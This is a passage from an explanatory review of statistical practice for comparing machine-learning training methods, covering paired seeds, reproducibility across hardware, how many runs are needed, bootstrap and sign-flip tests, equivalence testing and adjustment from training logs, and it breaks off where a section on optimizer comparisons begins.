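Both intervals in each row come from the same 44 runs, analysed with and without pairing. Under the two objectives that include inequality, the interval excludes zero only with pairing. Under the output objective, where the correlation was lowest, pairing narrowed the interval by about 40%, but it still included zero. Pairing narrowed the interval for output per head the most, to a tenth of its unpaired width under the combined objective.

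Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because learning seems to settle into one of a few tax regimes, the seed largely decides which, and adding a basic income only adjusts the regime. The measurements fit this explanation. Under the combined objective, the two governments trained with the same seed typically differed in output by about 6% of the variation between seeds. However, the two versions differ only in one extra number that the government may set, and methods with less in common might not respond to a seed so similarly.

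### Does pairing cost nothing when the correlation is zero?

When the correlation is zero, the covariance term in the formula is also zero, so paired and ordinary evaluation have the same variance. Sharma says that pairing loses no efficiency in this case, but a researcher has to estimate the variance from the runs, and the paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom for that estimate.

The half-width of a 95% interval is the estimated standard error multiplied by a critical value from the $t$ distribution, which allows for error in that estimate. An unpaired analysis of methods with equal spread uses all $2n$ scores, which leaves $2n-2$ independent pieces of information about the spread after estimating two averages. A paired analysis has only $n$ differences, which leave $n-1$. With three seeds, the critical value is 4.30 for the paired analysis and 2.78 for the unpaired one, so the paired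 interval is 55% wider if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated and the estimated standard errors are equal.

The correlation at which the two intervals are equally wide follows from the formula. Pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so it pays off when $\rho$ exceeds $1 - (t_{2n-2}/t_{n-1})^2$, ignoring chance errors in the estimated spread:

| Seeds per method | Critical value, paired | Critical value, unpaired | Correlation needed to break even |
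|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

With 22 seeds, pairing widens the interval by about 3% when the methods' scores are uncorrelated, so Sharma's results stand. With three seeds, a common number, pairing helps only if the methods respond to seeds in a strongly similar way. A researcher can still share the seeds and analyse the scores as unpaired. This loses nothing at zero correlation, and when the correlation is positive it gives an interval that is too wide, which is the safer error. The researcher needs to choose the analysis before seeing the results, because anyone who computes both intervals and reports the narrower one will find too many differences. Sharma notes that pairing is worse than using independent seeds when the correlation is negative, so that seeds that help one method hurt the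 other.

The pairs also have to be independent of one another. Often they are not, because each seed also draws a new division of the same dataset, and such divisions overlap. *Beyond Differences* (2026) uses a correction for this that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. If the differences from two seeds have correlation $r$ and sample variance $s^2$, the variance of their average is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{r}{1-r}\right)$$

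instead of $s^2/n$. With ten seeds and $r = 0.2$, the standard error is almost twice what the plain paired test would give.

### When a shared seed is not shared randomness

Pairing works only if the same seed brings similar luck to both methods. This can fail because a program usually takes its random numbers in order from a single sequence. Suppose method A uses the first thousand numbers for its initial weights and the next one to pick its first training example. Method B has one more weight, so it uses number 1,001 for that weight and number 1,002 to pick its first example. From there on, every random choice in B uses a different number from the matching choice in A, so their luck is unrelated despite the shared seed.

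*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. Two simulations, one with a vaccine and one without, start from the same seed and stay identical until one uses a random number that the other does not. After that, every infection may differ, so a purely beneficial vaccine can appear to increase disease. Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own random number generator, whose starting point depends on the shared seed and the decision's name, and by fixing which number each simulated person receives at each step. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

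The same approach works for training. If initial weights, data order and dropout each have their own generator, an extra weight in one network does not change its data order. Some differences remain even with separate generators. Two networks with different architectures cannot start from the same weights, so at best they share the data order. Two online reinforcement-learning methods soon choose different actions and then learn from different experience.

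Two runs can also reach different solutions while using identical random numbers. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network partway, copied it, slightly changed one copy, and finished training both with the same batches and augmentations. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to solutions so different that averaging their weights gave a worse network than either. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable.

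A new loss function or optimizer changes the weights from the first step, so if two methods start from random weights, much of the seed's shared effect probably disappears early in training. Methods that adapt the same pretrained model should keep more of it. However, Kwok and colleagues compared solutions at a similar level of performance, and two networks with very different weights can still have correlated scores, as they would if some data orders are better for every method. Computing the correlation between the paired scores checks this directly and takes no extra runs, but with three seeds the result is too uncertain to be of much use.

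### The same seed on another machine

Running the same method twice with the same seed may still give different results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where a program gives the same result every time on one machine, from bitwise reproducibility, where it gives exactly the same result on different hardware. Rounding is one obstacle to bitwise reproducibility, because some chips compute $a \times b + c$ in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. The random numbers can also differ, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own generator and produce different sequences from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues replaced these with a generator that computes the $i$-th number directly from the seed and $i$, so the sequence is the same whichever machine does the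 work and however many processors share it.

Other causes lie outside the arithmetic. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) gives each run a time budget, so two runs with one seed can stop after different numbers of passes through the data if one machine is busier. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a search program calls a language model hosted by an outside provider. Eight runs with the same seed and the same starting samples gave different scores on 23 of 120 tasks, because the provider's model did not always return the same response. (Different seeds do not guarantee different runs either, since a data-loader bug can make them identical.)

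Sometimes none of this changes the score. *WinDOM* (2026) evaluated one finished model three times on different GPUs, always taking the model's most probable output, and got 278 of 510 questions right each time. Small differences are more likely to matter in training, because they can build up over thousands of steps. Lin and colleagues confirmed that their share-trading program, whose scores varied so widely under a single seed, always builds the same initial weights from that seed. They also trained copies of the network to imitate a simple trading rule. Pairs of copies with the same initial weights had on average 13.67 of their 15 shares in common, but their returns differed by up to 311 percentage points.

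Such noise limits how much pairing can help, because it is independent between the two runs of a pair. In the image generator of Dufour and colleagues, it made up only about 1% of the variance between seeds, so it would hardly reduce the benefit of pairing. In the trading program, sharing a seed between two methods would probably help very little.

Removing the noise takes extra computing time. PyTorch's deterministic mode slows training by 20–30%, according to *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*. That study instead replaced only the one operation that caused trouble in its baseline network, which added about 1% to computing time, and confirmed that repeated runs on the same hardware ended with identical weights. Getting identical results on different hardware has slowed training much more. Donaghy and colleagues' software trained a language model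 with 1.6 billion weights 5.2 to 6.8 times more slowly than ordinary PyTorch. More recently, *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical training of a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, using a method designed for low overhead. DeepSeek's V4 language model has a fully deterministic training system, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

Reproducing a training run bit for bit lets an outsider check how a developer trained a model, which was Donaghy and colleagues' aim. It matters less for comparing methods because, as Lin and colleagues point out, fixing the order of the arithmetic makes repeated runs with the same seed agree but doesn't change how much results vary between seeds.

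### Thirty paired seeds and a memory advantage

Reveron-Fonseca's study controlled seeds about as carefully as a small study can. It ran on one laptop processor, where rerunning the pilot's seeds reproduced the final weights bit for bit. In the task, a program on a small grid sees only the few squares in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, with a smaller reward the longer it takes. The study compared an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step, with an MLP, a simpler network that responds only to its current input.

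With 30 paired seeds, the LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one. Sharing seeds seems to have added no precision. The standard deviation across seeds was 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, so with independent seeds the differences would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The published interval also implies about 12, so the results of these two quite different architectures were nearly uncorrelated across seeds.

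To find out where the variation came from, Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved network three more times. For $M$ maps and $R$ replays per map, the variance of one seed's score on a fixed set of maps is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed} \times \text{map}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{MR}.$$

The first term is the real difference between training seeds. The middle term arises because some maps are easier for one trained network than for another. The last term is evaluation noise, which arises because the networks choose actions partly at random, so the same network does not always succeed on the same map. The effect of a map being harder for every network cancels when networks are compared on shared maps, just as the dataset effect does.

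Evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance in the gap. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that 11 paired seeds would detect a true difference of 10 points in final success. The study also recorded whether each run had learned the task, based on two good results in a row during training. This yes-or-no verdict was 76% evaluation noise, and replaying the same saved networks changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the verdict would take 93 seeds. More replays help with the verdict, while final success needs more seeds. Claims about new maps mostly need more maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed set of 64 maps, but 178 if the claim covers other maps.

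The gap was therefore real and repeatable, and it looked like the value of memory. But the LSTM was also four times larger than the MLP, and it could count steps, which matters when time is limited and the reward shrinks. Reveron-Fonseca trained further networks on new seeds and tested them on 64 maps that no network had seen:

| Network | Told the time step? | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|
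| LSTM | No | 95.0% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | No | 67.0% |
| MLP of the LSTM's size | No | 65.1% |
| MLP of the LSTM's size | Yes | 91.7% |
| Small MLP | No | 61.9% |
| Small MLP | Yes | 90.7% |

A memory-free network of the LSTM's size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM when given the time step as an input. The plan required the LSTM to lead by at least 15 points for the result to count as support for memory. Size alone explained about 9% of the gap between the small MLP and the LSTM, and the time step explained about 78%. Some of these comparisons use only ten seeds, and Reveron-Fonseca added the large MLP without the time step after seeing part of the results. The study covers only one task and one training algorithm.

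The original 30 seeds could not have exposed the mistake, because in all 30 pairs the LSTM could count steps and the MLP could not. More seeds would have narrowed the interval around 25 points and made the wrong explanation seem better supported.

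## How many runs are enough to say that one method beats another?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing ways to teach existing language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they built five more training sets, and they scored the resulting models on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. Then they trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any difference they had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

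The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, covers none of this variation because the questions were the same each time. Most of the drop in the second run came from logic, where it scored 35.6, against about 55 in the other two runs. It also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the others. The scores therefore look more like two successes and a partial failure than like a bell curve.

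Other measurements varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek on almost every question, whereas the original model did so on none of 1,000. Three runs were enough to establish that effect but far too few to rank training recipes by accuracy.

### From the size of a gap to a number of runs

Suppose method A is truly better than method B by $\Delta$, both have standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, and a researcher trains each $n$ times. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. In a test at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the methods differ only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the methods are equally good, this conclusion is wrongly reached one time in twenty.

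Observed gaps scatter around $\Delta$, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time. To pass 90% of the time, it has to lie a further 1.28 standard errors above the threshold. The probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size when it exists is its power. Setting $\Delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

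$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2, \qquad z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96,\quad z_\beta \approx 1.28.$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, takes about 11 seeds per method. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. They could not run enough seeds for either. They kept one accuracy finding, a 6.9-point gap between two training recipes, because they had estimated it across 15 independently trained models.

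With three runs per method, a test would detect a true gap of 6.3 points only about 42% of the time, even if the researcher knew the standard deviation $\sigma$ exactly. The observed gap would have to exceed 7.0 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result would overstate the improvement.

Only the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation matters:

| True gap between the methods | Runs per method for 90% power |
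|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 21 |
| Half a standard deviation | 84 |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 336 |

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, and estimating it from the same runs adds one or two runs to the smaller entries. For the noisiest of Huang's image classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.69 points, detecting a one-point improvement takes about ten runs per method. For the least noisy, at 0.13 points, one run per method would be enough, but a researcher would need several more to learn that the standard deviation is so low.

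Three runs give a very poor estimate of $\sigma$. If scores follow a bell curve, the ratio $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $s$ is the standard deviation measured from $k$ runs. For three runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38, so a measured value of 4.4 is compatible with any true value from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The table shows how the range narrows if further runs keep giving 4.4:

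| Runs behind the estimate of 4.4 | 95% range for the true standard deviation | Runs per method to detect a 6.3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 | 3 to 405 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 | 4 to 85 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 | 5 to 35 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 | 6 to 22 |

The "11 seeds" in the Greek study could therefore have been 3 or 400.

### Why extra seeds stop helping

The sample-size formula assumes that the runs are independent. Usually they are not, because researchers tune a method once and then reuse the chosen hyperparameters for every run. The sweep may have picked a configuration that happened to suit the seed and data split it was tested on. That choice affects all later runs, so averaging them cannot remove its effect.

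Repeated seeds on a single dataset ran into the same limit, and the correlated-runs formula of Bouthillier and colleagues covers both cases. If $k$ runs have average correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent runs, where

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.1 between runs means that a tenth of the variance comes from luck they share. Even at this low correlation, the average of 10 runs is only as precise as the average of 5.3 independent ones. With 100 runs the equivalent number is 9.2, and with 1,000 it is 9.9. The limit is $1/\rho$, here 10.

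Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much computing this takes by comparing two procedures. The complete procedure runs a new hyperparameter sweep for every repetition, while the other shares a single sweep across all repetitions. One hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours of computing, about 51 times as much as the 21 hours for one hundred repetitions with a shared sweep. The earlier result that 100 runs with new initial weights are equivalent to at most two complete repetitions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the results of those runs.

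Varying every source of randomness except the sweep worked much better and took no extra compute. The average of 100 such runs was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. Each run becomes a little noisier, but the average becomes more precise because whatever a researcher holds fixed is a single random draw that all the runs share. Letting it vary turns part of that shared error into noise that averages out.

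This argument applies to claims about a method, including its tuning procedure. A researcher who only wants to know how one configuration performs can keep it fixed, and runs with different seeds are then a fair sample.

### Share draws between methods, change them between repeats

A good design gives each repeat its own data split and seed, and uses them for both methods. Chance effects that A and B share within a repeat cancel when their scores are subtracted, which makes the comparison more precise. If ten runs of A shared a split or seed, its effect would stay in their average and make that average less precise.

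Suppose each score has a variance of 1 and there are ten repeats. If every run uses separate draws, the average difference between the two methods has a variance of $2/10 = 0.20$. Sharing draws within each repeat, with a correlation of 0.5 between the methods' scores, halves this to 0.10. But if all ten repeats use the same split, and this gives the ten differences a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the variance rises to $0.10 \times (1 + 9 \times 0.1) = 0.19$, almost as high as with separate draws.

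Bouthillier and colleagues recommend such a design and advise researchers to pair when in doubt. They consider pairing harmless even where it cannot help, as with the initial weights of two different architectures. That is true with 20 or 30 repeats, but with three, pairing can widen the interval, as the break-even correlations showed.

### Three rules for declaring a winner

After collecting scores, a team still needs a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. Bouthillier and colleagues tested three such rules by simulation. They drew scores for two imaginary methods from normal distributions, with variances taken from their own training runs, and varied how much better A really was.

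One rule is to run each method once and conclude that A is better if it leads by a set threshold. A second rule applies the same threshold to each method's average over 50 runs. The threshold is about two standard deviations, which matched the average improvement in published results. The third rule uses the probability of outperforming, $P(A > B)$, which is the chance that a run of A beats a run of B.

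To apply the third rule, a researcher computes the share of paired runs that A wins. The researcher then draws the same number of pairs at random with replacement, recomputes the share, and repeats this many times. This is the bootstrap applied to scores instead of training examples, and the middle 95% of the recomputed shares form a confidence interval. A is the winner if the lower end is above 0.5, which makes luck alone an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, which means the advantage may be large enough to matter. If A wins 35 of 50 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83, so A passes.

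| Rule | Declares a winner when there is none | Misses a real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages did poorly because the threshold was fixed, even though 50 runs contain far more information than one. A method that beats its rival 75% of the time leads by only about 0.95 standard deviations, less than half of what the rule requires. More runs make the average more accurate, so it becomes more certain that such a method will miss the threshold. A $t$-test also compares averages, but its threshold shrinks as runs accumulate, and Bouthillier and colleagues say that this adjustment allows better control of missed improvements. Their table is therefore much stronger evidence against fixed thresholds than against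 averages.

The probability of outperforming also does not measure the size of the lead. If scores barely vary between runs, a method that is only 0.05 points better can win nearly every pair. Reporting the average gap next to the probability solves this. The error rates may also be too optimistic for methods that occasionally fail outright, like the Greek model, because the simulated scores followed bell curves.

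For an advantage of 0.75, a standard sample-size formula for this kind of test gives

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(0.75 - 0.5)}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

runs per method, with 5% false alarms and 95% power. For an advantage of 0.55, the same calculation gives more than 700.

Comparing many methods requires even more runs. At the 5% level, 20 comparisons between equally good methods produce one false winner on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests, among other remedies, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, and each comparison needs about 76% more runs for the same power. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that in competitions with hundreds of entrants the choice of winner is partly arbitrary.

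### One score for many tasks

Reinforcement-learning researchers often compare methods on dozens of tasks, with a handful of runs on each, and then need a single overall score. A few tasks with extreme scores can dominate the mean. Google's *RLiable* (2021) explains that the median has the opposite weakness, because it would not change even if up to half of the tasks had scores of zero.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the interquartile mean, a compromise between the two. The calculation has five steps:

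1. Put all tasks on a common scale, for instance with 0 for random play and 1 for a skilled human.
2. Pool the scores of every run on every task. Ten runs on 20 tasks give 200 scores.
3. Discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest.
4. Draw new runs at random with replacement, separately within each task so that every task keeps its ten runs, and recompute the interquartile mean.
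5. Repeat the redrawing thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The mean of the eight scores 5, 20, 30, 50, 54, 66, 75 and 400 is 87.5, which is higher than seven of them. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the other four, which gives 50. It varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next because it uses half of the scores, while the median uses only the middle one or two.

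Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published comparisons on Atari games and found that conclusions drawn from single summary numbers often differed from those of a fuller analysis. Their method assumes that the runs on each task are independent and treats the tasks as fixed, since step 4 redraws only runs. The interval therefore describes how results would vary with new seeds on the same games.

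Step 3 may trim away all the failures of a method that collapses in one run out of five. This suits someone who can retrain after a failure but misleads someone who cannot. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) combines the interquartile mean with performance profiles, which are curves that show the share of runs exceeding each possible score. These curves include the failed runs, and one method is better throughout if its curve lies above the other's at every score.

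Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable when there are few runs, because resampling can only repeat scores that already occurred. On average, the variance estimated by resampling $n$ runs is $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, which is half for two runs and two thirds for three. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated intervals that should contain the true difference 95% of the time. Intervals from two runs per method contained it 84% of the time when differences between seeds dominated, and 73% of the time when the models' errors on individual test items were very similar. With five to eight runs, coverage in the first setting recovered to about 95%.

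Intervals made by resampling only the test items, with the trained models kept fixed, did far worse. In the noisiest setting, they contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs were used. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default for most comparisons, but advises checking whether the scores allow a $t$ interval, which needs fewer runs. With three or four runs, the $t$ interval is usually the safer choice, although that is too little data to check its bell-curve assumption.

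### What three paired runs can show

A researcher who can do only a few runs can also bootstrap paired differences, as Du (2025) proposes in *When +1% Is Not Enough*. For each seed, the researcher trains the old and new versions of a method and records the difference in accuracy. Resampling these differences with replacement gives an interval for the average gain. Du uses a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew.

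The next step is a sign-flip test. If the two versions were equally good and the differences symmetric around zero, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random many times, and the $p$-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the original average. Du claims an improvement only if the whole interval lies above zero and the $p$-value is below 0.05.

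Du tried the procedure with three seeds on small changes to the training of an image classifier and a news classifier:

| Change | Average gain (points) | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip $p$ | Unpaired $t$-test $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, softened labels | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Images, softened labels and stronger augmentation | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| News, softened labels | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
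| News, softened labels and dropped words | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The procedure never declared an improvement, and with three seeds it could not have done so whatever the results, though Du presents this as deliberate caution. Three differences have $2^3 = 8$ possible sign patterns. Even if all three differences are positive, however large, two patterns (all positive and all negative) give an average as extreme as the observed one, so the smallest possible $p$-value is $2/8 = 0.25$. Five seeds give at best $2/32 = 0.0625$, although Du expects the procedure to detect moderate effects from five seeds upward. A researcher needs at least six to get below 0.05, since the minimum is then $2/64 = 0.031$.

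With only three runs, the bootstrap interval finds differences too easily. A plain 95% interval from three differences extends from the smallest to the largest, so it excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. This happens one time in four even when the two methods are equally good. The sign-flip test in Du's rule prevents these false alarms, but with three runs it also prevents the rule from detecting any real difference.

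Du's experiments do not show which test was right about the news classifier. They compared a method with itself to check for false alarms, but both versions used the same seeds and code, so every difference was exactly zero and any test would have passed. The $t$-test's small $p$-values may be correct, since the gains were similar for every seed. A $t$-test can reach significance with three runs because, unlike the sign-flip test, it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve.

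### Showing that two methods are equally good

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as proof that a method that uses fewer resources matches an established one. In the Greek study, for example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 best-structured examples from a larger pool and another on 15,607 picked at random. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, and the researchers concluded that selecting data does nothing. If each score came from one run and the standard deviation of 4.4 points applies, the standard error of the gap is 6.2 points, so the result is compatible with selection helping or hurting by more than ten points.

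Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the methods differ by at least a margin $\delta$. The researcher chooses $\delta$ beforehand as the largest difference that would not matter in practice. To conclude that the methods are equivalent, one test at the 5% level has to reject the claim that A is worse by $\delta$ or more, and another at the same level has to reject the claim that A is better by $\delta$ or more. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

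Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier experiment by Knopov, which compared two ways of training an image classifier that also has to flag unfamiliar images. The score was the probability that the model ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. With two runs each, the methods averaged 0.7022 and 0.7079. The observed gap of 0.0056 was within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, almost four times as wide as the permitted range of −0.01 to +0.01.

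The number of runs follows from the same reasoning as before. If the methods are truly equal and each has standard deviation $\tau$ between runs, certifying this with probability $\pi$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For $\tau = 0.0080$ and $\pi = 0.8$, this gives 11 runs per method, and a correction for small samples raises it to 12. With two runs, the chance of certifying equivalence was only about 3%, even if the methods were equivalent.

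| Margin | Runs per method for 80% power, if the methods are truly equal |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 (Knopov and Shvai advise at least 5) |
| 0.015 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.0075 | 21 |
| 0.005 | 45 |

The estimate of 12 runs assumes that the two methods are truly equal, which is the most favourable case. If the real difference is the observed 0.0056, showing that the methods differ by less than 0.01 takes about 42 runs. Because $\tau$ was estimated from only two runs per method, the 12 could also be anything from 4 to about 430.

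Knopov and Shvai then turned to public collections of trained models. For copies of BERT that differed in their pretraining seed, a margin of one percentage point needed 3 runs per method on one language task (again, they would use at least 5) and 636 on another. The numbers differ because the standard deviation was 0.2 points on the first task and 6.1 on the second, which has only 277 test questions and is unstable to train on. On a collection of small image classifiers, ten pairs with matched seeds were enough to show that two common optimizers, Adam and SGD, were equivalent to within one point. If they had used only two of the ten pairs, 2 to 4% of the possible choices would have led to that conclusion.

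The method assumes that the runs are independent, that their averages roughly follow a bell curve, and that the margin is fixed before anyone sees the results. Knopov and Shvai chose the margin for the first experiment only at the analysis stage, and they treat that example as an illustration. If all runs use the same test set, the conclusion applies only to that test set.

### Precision from the training logs

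Researchers can also make a comparison more precise by using the loss and other measurements that training programs already log throughout each run. If runs that do well early also tend to end well, part of the variation in final results is predictable, and researchers can subtract it.

Huang tested this on nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, with 50 runs each. The early measurement $X$ was the loss on held-out validation images a third of the way through training. For each run, the adjusted score is

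$$Y^{\text{adj}} = Y - \theta\,(X - \bar{X}),$$

where $Y$ is the final accuracy, $\bar{X}$ the average early loss for that method, and $\theta$ the slope of a line fitted to the method's runs. Huang fitted the slope on four fifths of the runs and applied it to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that no run influenced its own adjustment. If $X$ and $Y$ have correlation $r$, the variance falls by up to $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 removes at most a quarter.

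Each method needs its own line. Two methods may differ in early loss because one learns better, and a common line would then subtract part of the difference under study. Huang also kept the plain difference in averages as the estimate and used the adjusted scores only for the interval.

With 50 runs per method, adjustment narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9 to 8.8%. Getting the 8.8% reduction without adjustment would take about 20% more runs. With ten runs per method, adjustment widened all nine intervals, by up to 12.4%, because error in the fitted slope adds noise. By Huang's rule of thumb, adjustment helps only if the squared correlation exceeds one divided by the number of runs used to fit the slope.

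Each run logged hundreds of measurements that might have been better predictors of final accuracy, but picking the one that correlated best with it raised the variance in six of the nine combinations. In hindsight, all nine had useful measurements, but fifty runs were too few to tell them from measurements that correlated by chance.

To check for false alarms, Huang repeatedly split 50 runs of one model into two groups of 25 and compared them as if they were different methods. The adjusted intervals contained zero 94.8% of the time on average, close to the intended 95%, although the false-alarm rate reached 7.1% for one combination. The technique assumes that the researcher picks the measurement in advance and does not also use it to choose which saved model to report. With only three to five runs, which is what most papers are limited to, the technique makes comparisons worse.

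### When the first few runs happen to agree

A narrow confidence interval from a few runs can mean only that those runs happened to agree. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator in which robots learn tasks while keeping unsafe behaviour under a limit. Its speed let them train eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measure how the 95% interval around the average final score narrows as seeds are added. The interval's half-width was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank little after that. They used ten seeds for their main results. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the average with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

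On two tasks, one where a robot arm reaches for a target and one where the robot pushes a block to a goal, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20. The first three runs gave similar results but the next 17 did not match them, and a researcher could not have known this from the three-seed interval.

If scores followed a bell curve, a $t$ interval from three runs would be narrower than one from 20 only about one time in 30. The figures from Tomilin and colleagues are averages over eight methods, which makes pure luck even less likely. Occasional failed runs probably explain the narrower intervals. If one run in five fails, three runs all succeed about half the time, and their scores then give no information about later failures.

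The Greek study came close to the same mistake. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only the seeds that scored 76.2 and 76.4, they would have measured a standard deviation of 0.14 points instead of 4.4. They would then have calculated from the sample-size formula that one run per recipe was enough to detect a 3.2-point effect.

Planning a large experiment from a small pilot is therefore risky. Knopov and Shvai measured the risk on 1,000 copies of one image classifier, a few of which had ended up much worse than the rest. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, put its standard deviation into the equivalence formula, and drew as many fresh runs as the formula required. The target was 80% power, but the procedure reached only 66% at a margin of 1.73 points and 60% at a margin of 1 point. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. A pilot of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including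 none of the worst 5% of seeds.

Part of the shortfall remained when they replaced the real scores with draws from a bell curve, because a variance estimated from a few runs falls below the true value more often than above it. Knopov and Shvai's remedy is to plan with the 80% one-sided upper confidence bound on the variance. With a pilot of five runs per method, this multiplies the measured variance by about 1.7. Power rose to 80% and 78%, and the average number of runs at the wider margin rose from 34 to 50, including the pilot. The same multiplier can be used when planning to detect a difference, because the required number of runs is proportional to the variance there too.

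## When can a hyperparameter sweep be trusted?

Researchers have to choose a method's configuration before they can average its scores over seeds, and they usually choose it with a sweep. In offline reinforcement learning, researchers have found that this choice can change a score more than the seed does.

A tuning sweep tries many configurations to pick the best one, while a sensitivity sweep tries many to see how much the score, or the conclusion, changes. The same training runs can serve both purposes. A tuning sweep is misleading if one method got a better search than its rival, or if the researcher reports the winning score without accounting for selection. A sensitivity sweep is misleading if the researcher mistakes seed variation for the effect of a setting, or if seed variation hides a real effect.

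Sweeps commonly choose configurations in one of three ways. Grid search takes a few values of each hyperparameter and trains every combination, so five values of four hyperparameters need 625 runs. If only the learning rate matters, the grid has tested just five values of it. Random search draws every hyperparameter afresh for each run, so 625 runs test 625 learning rates. Quasi-random search, a variant, spreads the draws more evenly than chance would. One-at-a-time variation changes one hyperparameter at a time from a baseline configuration. With four alternative values for each of four hyperparameters, this takes 16 runs plus the baseline.

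### Why a fully tuned Adam should not lose to momentum

Comparisons of optimizers show how much the search matters. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight a small step against its gradient $g_t$, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Momentum steps along a running average of recent gradients instead. Adam also divides the step by a measure of how large recent gradients have been:

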